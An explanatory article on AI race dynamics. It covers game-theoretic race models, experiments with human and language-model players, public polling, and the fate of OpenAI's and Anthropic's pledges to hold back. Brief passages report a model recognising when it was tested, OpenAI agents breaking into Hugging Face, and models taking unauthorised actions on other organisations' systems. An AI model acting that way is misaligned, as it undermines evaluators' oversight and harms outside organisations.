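# Pressure to rush advanced AI, and proposals to reduce it

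## What pushes companies and governments to hurry

In artificial intelligence (AI), race dynamics occur when each developer or state moves faster than it would like because it expects its rivals to move fast. The few companies at the centre of the race are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). All of them depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which engineers often measure in floating-point operations (FLOP).

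More than two years before ChatGPT came out, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), listed hazardous social conditions that could raise the risk of an AI catastrophe and put "unsafe development races" first. By 2026 the companies' own leaders were voicing the same worry. One weekend that September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the rate at which the best models improve, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts the episode and explains that agreement alone might change little because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

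### Two companies and one decision

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that needs three more months of safety tests. Each can wait or release now. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each company, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A releases now** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If company B waits, company A gets a payoff of 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing, because releasing gives it the market to itself for three months. If B releases, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. So A does better by releasing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both release and get 2, when each could have had 3 if both had waited. This is a collective action problem, in which each member of a group gains by abandoning a restraint that would benefit them all.

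Martin calls the companies' position a kind of prisoner's dilemma, the textbook name for the pattern in the table. But his point about assurance also fits a second game, in which a company prefers waiting together to releasing an under-tested model alone. Companies may have this preference because an accident could ruin them. A company that felt sure its rival would wait would then wait too, so reliable checks on both would be enough. In the table's game, a company does better by releasing even if its rival is certain to wait, so checks are not enough and somebody has to add a penalty. Chief executives who say they would slow down if the others did are in effect claiming to be in the second game. It is hard to tell from outside whether they are, and formal race models lead to different recommendations for the two games.

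Competition can become a race to the bottom, in which safety standards fall, or a race to the top, in which they rise because staff, customers or the public reward care. The first kind of competition has influenced at least one company's rules. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, as Rodriguez (2026) noted in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

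### ChatGPT and its rivals, November 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had its own conversational model, LaMDA, but had kept it from the general public. In December, Google's managers told staff that a company that large had more reputation to lose than a start-up. The same month, the *New York Times* reported that managers had declared a "code red" over the threat to Google's search business.

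Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a version of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI chatbot inside. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The Verge* in an interview that he wanted people to know "we made them [Google] dance".

Both products had problems right away. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot produced hostile messages and declarations of love in long conversations, and on 17 February Microsoft limited sessions to five exchanges. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

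Google had the technology before November 2022, so its rival's release changed when Google was willing to let the public use it. The hurry also undermined OpenAI's own caution. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and was still testing it when Microsoft put an early version into Bing, five weeks before OpenAI's own launch. The damage was slight, though, and public use exposed the faults within days, so defenders of fast release can fairly cite the episode. It gives weaker support for quickly releasing models whose first serious fault would cause harm beyond embarrassing the maker.

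### What a company loses by waiting

Rodriguez names customers, investors and researchers as what a company risks when it holds back while its rivals release.

AI companies can easily lose customers because few are loyal to one chatbot. Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults in February 2026 which chatbots they ever use, and 44% named ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Only 49% use a chatbot at all, so the average user has more than two and can drop the weaker one without having to learn a new one. Companies can also still compete for the other half of US adults. Among people in paid work, 38% use a chatbot for their job, which an employer may pay for.

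Investors add to the pressure. Martin writes that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that safety concerns would delay his company's listing, and shares in AI companies fell in the week after the calls for a slowdown. They fell again after the Democrats won the November midterm elections. According to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026), investors feared closer scrutiny of data centres and slower development; Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, dropped 9.3% in a day and its competitor AMD 17.3%. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% in the same session, so either fear of an AI slowdown was probably not the only cause, or AI now makes up so much of the index that the two are hard to separate. Martin leans towards the second explanation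 for the economy as a whole. Forecasters expect AI investment to reach as much as 2.5% of US output in 2027, which gives the government its own reason to dislike a pause.

Companies compete hardest for the most senior researchers. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his team signing bonuses of $100 million; a Meta executive told his own staff that offers on that scale went to a handful of senior people. Researchers who can choose where they work tend to want to work on the most capable models, so a company that falls behind has trouble keeping them. Researchers can also press for less haste. Martin cites warnings from the companies' own researchers, including Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, as one reason for the timing of the September appeals.

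Leads in AI rarely last, which adds to these pressures. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, after Altman declared a "code red" of his own. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly after training it with a fraction of the compute. A developer that spends two extra months on testing may therefore release a model that is already second or third best.

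Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, would make a company that pauses fall even further behind. The process is "full" when no human takes part. Rodriguez gives the example of OpenAI pausing for a month. Today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. But if a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running day and night, it might make several months of progress in that month, and the gap would keep growing. OpenAI estimates that its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, though this measures work rather than progress. Rodriguez grants that nobody knows what would happen if AI took over the research entirely. Still, if executives merely think the example is plausible, each has a reason not to pause in the final stretch, when a pause would be most valuable.

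### Rivalry between states, and talk of a race

Governments fear being dominated by a rival as well as losing a market. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the reasoning. Some writers expect AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental tasks to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The first state to build it might then dominate the rest, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons. Others doubt this because countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal and spies could make any lead short-lived. But a government that sees even a modest chance of such domination has a motive to hurry, and its hurry alarms its rivals. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

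In Washington, the stated motive is to beat China to advanced AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), President Donald Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026 and has resisted a slowdown because he says China would gain. People disagree about how large the American lead is and whether a slowdown would forfeit it.

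Rendall and colleagues claim that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States is hurrying to beat a rival that has not fully joined the race, and may be giving China reasons to join.

Talk could have that effect in only one of the two games above. In the strict prisoner's dilemma it makes no difference, because each side hurries whatever it believes about the other. In the gentler game, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If a government that would hold back if its rival did hears the rival's president promise to win, it has to raise its estimate of the chance that the rival will hurry, and it speeds up. The rival's intelligence services then report the new effort, and the two countries are in a race. Talk of a race also has a domestic use. The Trump administration has tied winning to its promise to "dismantle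 unnecessary regulatory barriers", and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Companies that would rather not face regulation gain from that framing whether or not there is a race.

It is hard to say how much of the hurry comes from talk of a race. Rivalry over chips, trade and Taiwan would exist without it, and Chinese planners can see how many data centres are being built as well as read speeches. The case for dropping such language rests more on how little would be lost, even if the race is real, than on proof that the language has done harm.

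### Public opinion pulls the other way

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and three polling organisations found nearly the same share in 2026. Pew asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, with "not sure" as another option. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI's advance in a poll for *The Economist*. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults (margin of error 2.9 points) that asked whether AI technology in the United States is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace.

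| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The top figure barely moved between February and September, although AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer. The other columns are less comparable because Pew recorded 16% as not sure, while the AP-NORC answers add up to almost 100% without such a group. That may be why more people in the AP-NORC poll chose "about right" or "too slow". In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51% thought AI was moving faster than they had expected, but that wording measures surprise rather than what speed they would like.

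AP-NORC found that majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) think AI is developing too quickly. The argument for competing with China is less persuasive to the public than to policymakers in Washington. About eight in ten adults said human control of AI was a very or extremely important aim for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

People can have a view about speed without demanding a particular law. None of these questions covered what people would give up for a slower pace, and Pew's respondents doubted both the government and the companies that might set one. In that survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. The stock market's reaction to the midterms suggests that investors, at least, expect public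 opinion to turn into policy. One banker quoted by NDTV thought that capacity already under construction would keep new models coming through 2028 regardless.

### The case for competition

Not everyone regards the hurry as a problem. Critch and Krueger write about human extinction, but they begin by granting that AI could relieve poverty, automate medical research and speed up clean energy. If so, each year of delay would deprive people of those benefits. Rodriguez replies that a slowdown would apply to building more powerful models, while current ones would stay in use, and that nobody has come close to exhausting what current models can do. This answers only part of the objection, because a patient whose cure depends on a future model would still have to wait.

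Competition can also reward care and so create a race to the top. In Pew's survey, 45% of people who do not use chatbots said a major reason was that they distrust the chatbots' accuracy, and 54% said a major reason was worry about their own personal information. A company that fixed either problem would gain new customers.

Customers can reward only what they can see. They can notice when a model invents a fact, but not when it behaves well because it has recognised a test. Rodriguez reports that examiners found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. Critch and Krueger add that progress in safety could itself worsen the race, because better methods for making a system do what its owner wants could make competing institutions more willing to deploy. The market probably does push companies towards reliable products, but it pushes them much less to prevent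 the rare, severe failures that worry the people calling for a slowdown.

### Where people discuss it

The forums differ mostly in whom they can bind.

- **Companies** publish safety frameworks, and their chief executives write essays. A framework binds only the company that wrote it, which can also rewrite it.

- **Researchers** argue in preprints, on sites such as LessWrong and through open letters. Many of the proposals start there, and nobody there can enforce one.

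- **Legislatures and regulators** can bind every developer in their territory, including those that never volunteered. Bills are far more common than laws: one that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June 2026, to halt new data centres until safeguards exist, went to committee and has not passed.

- **Summits and the United Nations** bring in countries that have no frontier developer but would share the consequences. Their usual product is a declaration.

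- **Direct talks between the United States and China** involve the two states at the front of AI development, and so the two whose restraint would count for most. Outside experts also draft treaties in the hope that these governments will one day want a text.

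## What game models and experiments show about racing

A game with two moves, wait or release, can explain why two companies might both hurry, but not how much safety they would give up or what would make them give up less. To study those questions, researchers have built fuller models and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would want to change only its own. Since 2024 they have also paid people to play such a race, and in 2026 they had language models play it.

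### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

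A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse a team considers a rival's success than its own. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every capability, and the best team is ahead of the runner-up by some lead.

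1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by going just below *s* − lead.
2. Winning that way is worth about *s* − lead to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster.
3. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*.
4. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as (1 − *e*) × *s* is at least *s* − lead, which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead / *e*.

The leader picks the highest safety level that keeps it in front, so *s* = lead / enmity, or 1 if the ratio is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 it produces these results:

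| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the runner-up gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind, so it has no reason to move. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up would get 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.25 by staying behind, so it would overtake. The leader in this model would choose full safety if it could do so and still come first.

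This points to lowering enmity as a remedy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise to give away part of any enormous profits, and shows that this would work in the same way.

A longer lead also lowers the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. But if the runner-up becomes more afraid of losing and its enmity rises to 1, the risk returns to 60%. A government that widens its lead by holding a rival back would therefore lower the risk only if the rival's fear grew more slowly than the lead.

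### More teams and more information

The risk also depends on how many teams take part and what they know about each other. The table below gives the average risk, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with enmity set to 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
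| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk because the best two are likely to be closer together. Here the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Merging teams is the obvious remedy, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model that supports it, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more firms moves its resources towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. Extra teams reduce the risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

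Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that making capabilities public can lead teams to take more risk. If neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, each expects to win half the time. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, but it also adds a point of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so neither team gains by cutting safety and both stay fully safe. When capabilities are public, the leader has to cut safety to stay in front whenever the gap is less than 1, which happens in three out of four races between teams with random capabilities. Safety cannot go above 1 in the remaining races, so average safety is lower than when the teams know nothing.

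Ignorance about capabilities is safest in this model, but that does not make secrecy a good policy. Companies in 2026 can compare benchmark scores and use each other's products, so they already know roughly where they stand. When enmity is lower, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, two teams face a risk of 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues suggest more sharing in such races and more secrecy where enmity or the range of capabilities is larger, though they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

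### When rivals can watch and respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so no team can slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it does not. Two economists have since studied races in which teams can respond to each other in this way, and they reach a more favourable view of transparency.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving their technology until they stop for good. Only pushing the frontier further creates danger, so a firm that stops keeps its existing profits. If the risk is low compared with the profit from going on, a firm continues whatever its rival does, but if the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause on that condition.

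If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by the point where the extra profit from continuing alone no longer justifies the risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will have no reason to continue. But if firms learn that a rival has stopped only after a long enough delay, never stopping becomes an equilibrium, which is certain to end in disaster.

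The outcome also depends on trust if each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and when it is high, two rational firms almost always stop. At levels in between, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

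In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than capability can, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If racing at full speed raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety advances half as fast as capability can, staying level with safety lowers each firm's annual profit growth by about five percentage points. If racing also carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, the firms are better off both staying level with safety when that risk exceeds about 5%.

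Two firms may race even when both would be better off pacing. In the kind of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, firms race when the risk is low and pace when it is high. In the middle range, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Public commitments could help most in that range, even without penalties for breaking them. The model assumes that firms care only about their own lost profits, so firms that also cared about harm to others would pace more readily.

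Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If a company can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside knows about it, it can build a large lead before its rival responds. Disclosure of internal capabilities can remedy this, as can verification (checking that another party is keeping an agreement).

This result is more relevant to AI companies than the 2013 one, because they release models repeatedly and can react to each other. But Armstrong and colleagues identify a real danger that a leader may cut corners when it learns a rival is close behind. If an inspector could confirm that a company had slowed down without revealing how good its unreleased models were, rivals would get the useful information and less of the kind that encourages cutting corners.

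### Short races, long races and regulation

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied when a regulator should step in. In their model, developers race over many rounds. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which costs money, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and is faster (1.5 times as fast in their main example). Every round pays a small benefit, which the developers share according to speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that plays UNSAFE may suffer a setback and lose all its earnings, a risk that rises with the share of rounds in which it played UNSAFE. A monitor may also catch the developer playing UNSAFE, and the developer then earns nothing for that round.

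In one game model, some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start with SAFE and then copy their opponent's last move. Developers tend to imitate whoever earns more, so profitable strategies spread.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two developers split the prize if both are safe or both are unsafe, but the unsafe pair gets it 1.5 times as fast. The unsafe pair therefore does better unless an always-unsafe developer's chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.

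Imitation favours safety only at a much higher risk of a setback, because a safe developer wins nothing against an unsafe one. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and a developer is equally likely to meet either type. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, an average of 1/4. An unsafe developer that avoids a setback gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, an average of 3/4, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. Safety therefore does better only when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%.

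| Chance of a setback | Better for the developers together | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | SAFE | UNSAFE | Helpful |
| Above 78% | SAFE | SAFE | None |

Adding developers to a short race raises the upper limit of the middle range until the top range disappears. In a larger group, somebody is more likely to cut corners and win.

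In long races, regular income decides the outcome, not the prize. Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and the benefit at 4 a round, so the prize is worth 100 a round over 100 rounds but only 0.01 over a million. Safe and conditionally safe developers then tend to take over, sometimes when the group would earn more by taking risks. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round after paying for safety, while two unsafe ones earn 2 each if nobody catches them, so the pair does better being unsafe as long as the chance of a setback is below 50%. In such cases, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking and monitoring less.

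The model therefore supports safety rules for short races with a moderate risk, and it gives a reason to leave some other races alone. The second conclusion depends heavily on whose welfare counts, and Han and colleagues measure only the developers' average earnings. Even when a setback can hurt every developer in the race, the model leaves out customers and bystanders. In the table, a one-in-three chance of ruin is acceptable in return for 50% more speed. That might be a reasonable gamble for a start-up with its own money, but it would be a terrible one if the setback killed people. Counting harm to the public would lower the 33% threshold, so enforcing safety would help in more cases.

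### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of this race on people. They recruited 471 volunteers online, of whom 340 finished. The volunteers played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race, and saw each other's choices and progress after every round. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The points for each round were as follows:

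| | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Safe** | You 1, opponent 1 | You 0.6, opponent 2.4 |
| **You play Unsafe** | You 2.4, opponent 0.6 | You 2, opponent 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The company further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each. Only a winner or tied winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner that had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds would face a 40% chance under the 60% maximum.

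The expected earnings below follow from these rules, and the last column gives what players did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Each earns if both are always Safe | Each earns if both are always Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but participants did not. A separate gambling task, meant to measure each person's willingness to take risks, did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe significantly more often than the other two.

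This may be partly because the rules make a little cheating very attractive. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, one Unsafe round out of nine wins outright. Even under the 90% maximum, that round brings only a 10% chance of a setback, and it doubles the prize. A penalty proportional to the number of violations does little to deter the first one.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data and found that the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. The odds of playing Unsafe were roughly twice as high after the opponent had played it.

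Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which gave the paper its title, but the evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis excludes each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated odds of playing Unsafe rose with the size of their lead. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and say they do not establish causation.

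These results suggest that reassuring a company about its rivals, through measures such as monitoring and credible commitments, would work better than simply making risky behaviour more dangerous for the company itself. If the result about falling behind holds up, the companies in second and third place need the most attention, and an agreement that froze their disadvantage could backfire. However, the players were volunteers playing for £2, and a company's board may not behave as they did. The game also leaves out harm to others, which might make people more careful, and investors, who might make them less careful.

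### Language models playing the race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game 60 times each. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, they compared the models' first five rounds with those of the human players.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
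| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The remaining model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Most of the models played rigidly, which the averages do not show. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Humans used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. It played Unsafe on nearly every decision when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Humans' choices barely differed between maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

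When the instructions described the company's executive as risk-loving instead of cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, so more rivals did not steadily produce more risk. This is weak evidence against the theory, since the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players.

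It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. In some versions, its choices changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters. A model's choice of SAFE or UNSAFE in this experiment is therefore weak evidence of how safe it is in general use.

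Researchers could test a proposed treaty or regulation on thousands of simulated companies at little cost, but the outcome could depend mostly on which model played the companies and how the prompt was worded. If a real company let AI agents make decisions about speed and safety, the wording of the agents' instructions would deserve as much scrutiny as the company's published safety policy.

### Where the models depart from reality

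*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that whether the work of Han and his colleagues applies to real companies depends on its assumptions. The same is true of the other models, and some of their assumptions affect which remedies look best.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues treats safety as a single quantity, and any increase in it slows development. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, objected that a system needs some safety to work in the real world. Training an AI system to follow instructions, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell. The game models fit slow testing for rare, severe failures much better than everyday reliability, so rules and inspections should concentrate on that testing.

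The game models assume that players know exactly how dangerous each choice is, but AI developers disagree widely about this. If several companies make honest but different estimates, the one that most underestimates the danger will tend to move fastest. The real risk would then be higher than the models' formulas imply, even with low enmity and a comfortable lead. Independent testing would help by giving rivals a common estimate, as well as by catching cheats.

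Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity toward one another, but an American company may mind losing to another American company much less than losing to a Chinese one. In their formula, the runner-up's willingness to gamble limits how cautious the leader can be, so better relations among American companies would do little for safety if the company close behind were Chinese. Two-player models leave this problem out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a symmetric race between two players, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be players.

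The assumption that there is one prize probably matters most. So far AI has had no finish line, and several companies earn billions at once. That looks more like the long race of Han and colleagues, in which safe developers can do well. But if recursive self-improvement let one company pull permanently ahead, the last stretch would be a short race for an enormous prize. In the same model, unsafe developers win such a race unless the risk to themselves is very high. People who expect this to happen have good reason to want binding rules before the last stretch begins, while those who expect companies to keep trading places can rely more on disclosure and voluntary pacing.

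## Company promises to hold back, and how they fared

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Voluntary pacing works only if a company holds back even when doing so hurts its business. In written commitments, OpenAI said in 2018 that it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was about to succeed, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. By the spring of 2026, neither promise constrained the company that made it much. Later that year, however, both companies stopped some of their training after their models took unauthorised actions on other organisations' systems.

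### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage before AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

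In theory, this is a strong remedy. It would reduce the number of teams just when the race was most dangerous. It would also bring enmity close to zero, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model allows the leading team to take full safety precautions.

OpenAI alone decides whether the clause applies. It would have to conclude that the other project shared its values, took safety seriously, had a better than even chance of building AGI within two years and was ahead of OpenAI. A company near the front can nearly always find one of these conditions unmet. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for help, since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, but the two companies have competed ever since. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence on how AGI turned out, which gives it a reason to keep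 going.

OpenAI does not appear ever to have invoked the clause. In 2023 it still cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as one of the ways its structure gave it good incentives. The company removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention in it of stepping aside for anyone. OpenAI now expected to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, which it can do while continuing to compete.

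OpenAI did not formally withdraw the old promise, and the Charter, including that clause, was still on its website in June 2026. The company may have kept the promise, if no rival has yet met the trigger. Nobody outside OpenAI could show that one has, because the trigger depends on odds that the company itself estimates.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge was easier to check. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model at each level would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause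 training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced Anthropic's safety procedures.

The pledge seems to have done some good while it lasted. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. Because these were ready, it did not need to pause. A safety team can make a good case for staff and money if late work on its part would delay the next model. The idea also spread. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds, and GovAI counts frameworks of this kind among the foundations of AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

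Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and fix shortcomings it had found in more than two years of use. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but this had not happened. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

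Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused to work on safety while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, which could lead to "a world that is less safe". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", regular risk reports with outside review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

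The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some had stopped believing safety commitments from any AI company. They expected Anthropic to make some effort, but none that would interfere much with its business plans. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic could not.

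Anthropic's argument is reasonable up to a point. A company that waits while its rival releases gets the worst result in both of the simple games described earlier, and a long pause by one careful company might well leave less careful ones in the lead. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and could have made the same argument then. It seems to have expected others to follow. If so, its pledge depended on a condition it didn't state. Only a month before the change, Amodei had said he would favour a pause if others paused too. If Anthropic had written that condition into the policy from the start, it could have kept its promise without having to pause alone.

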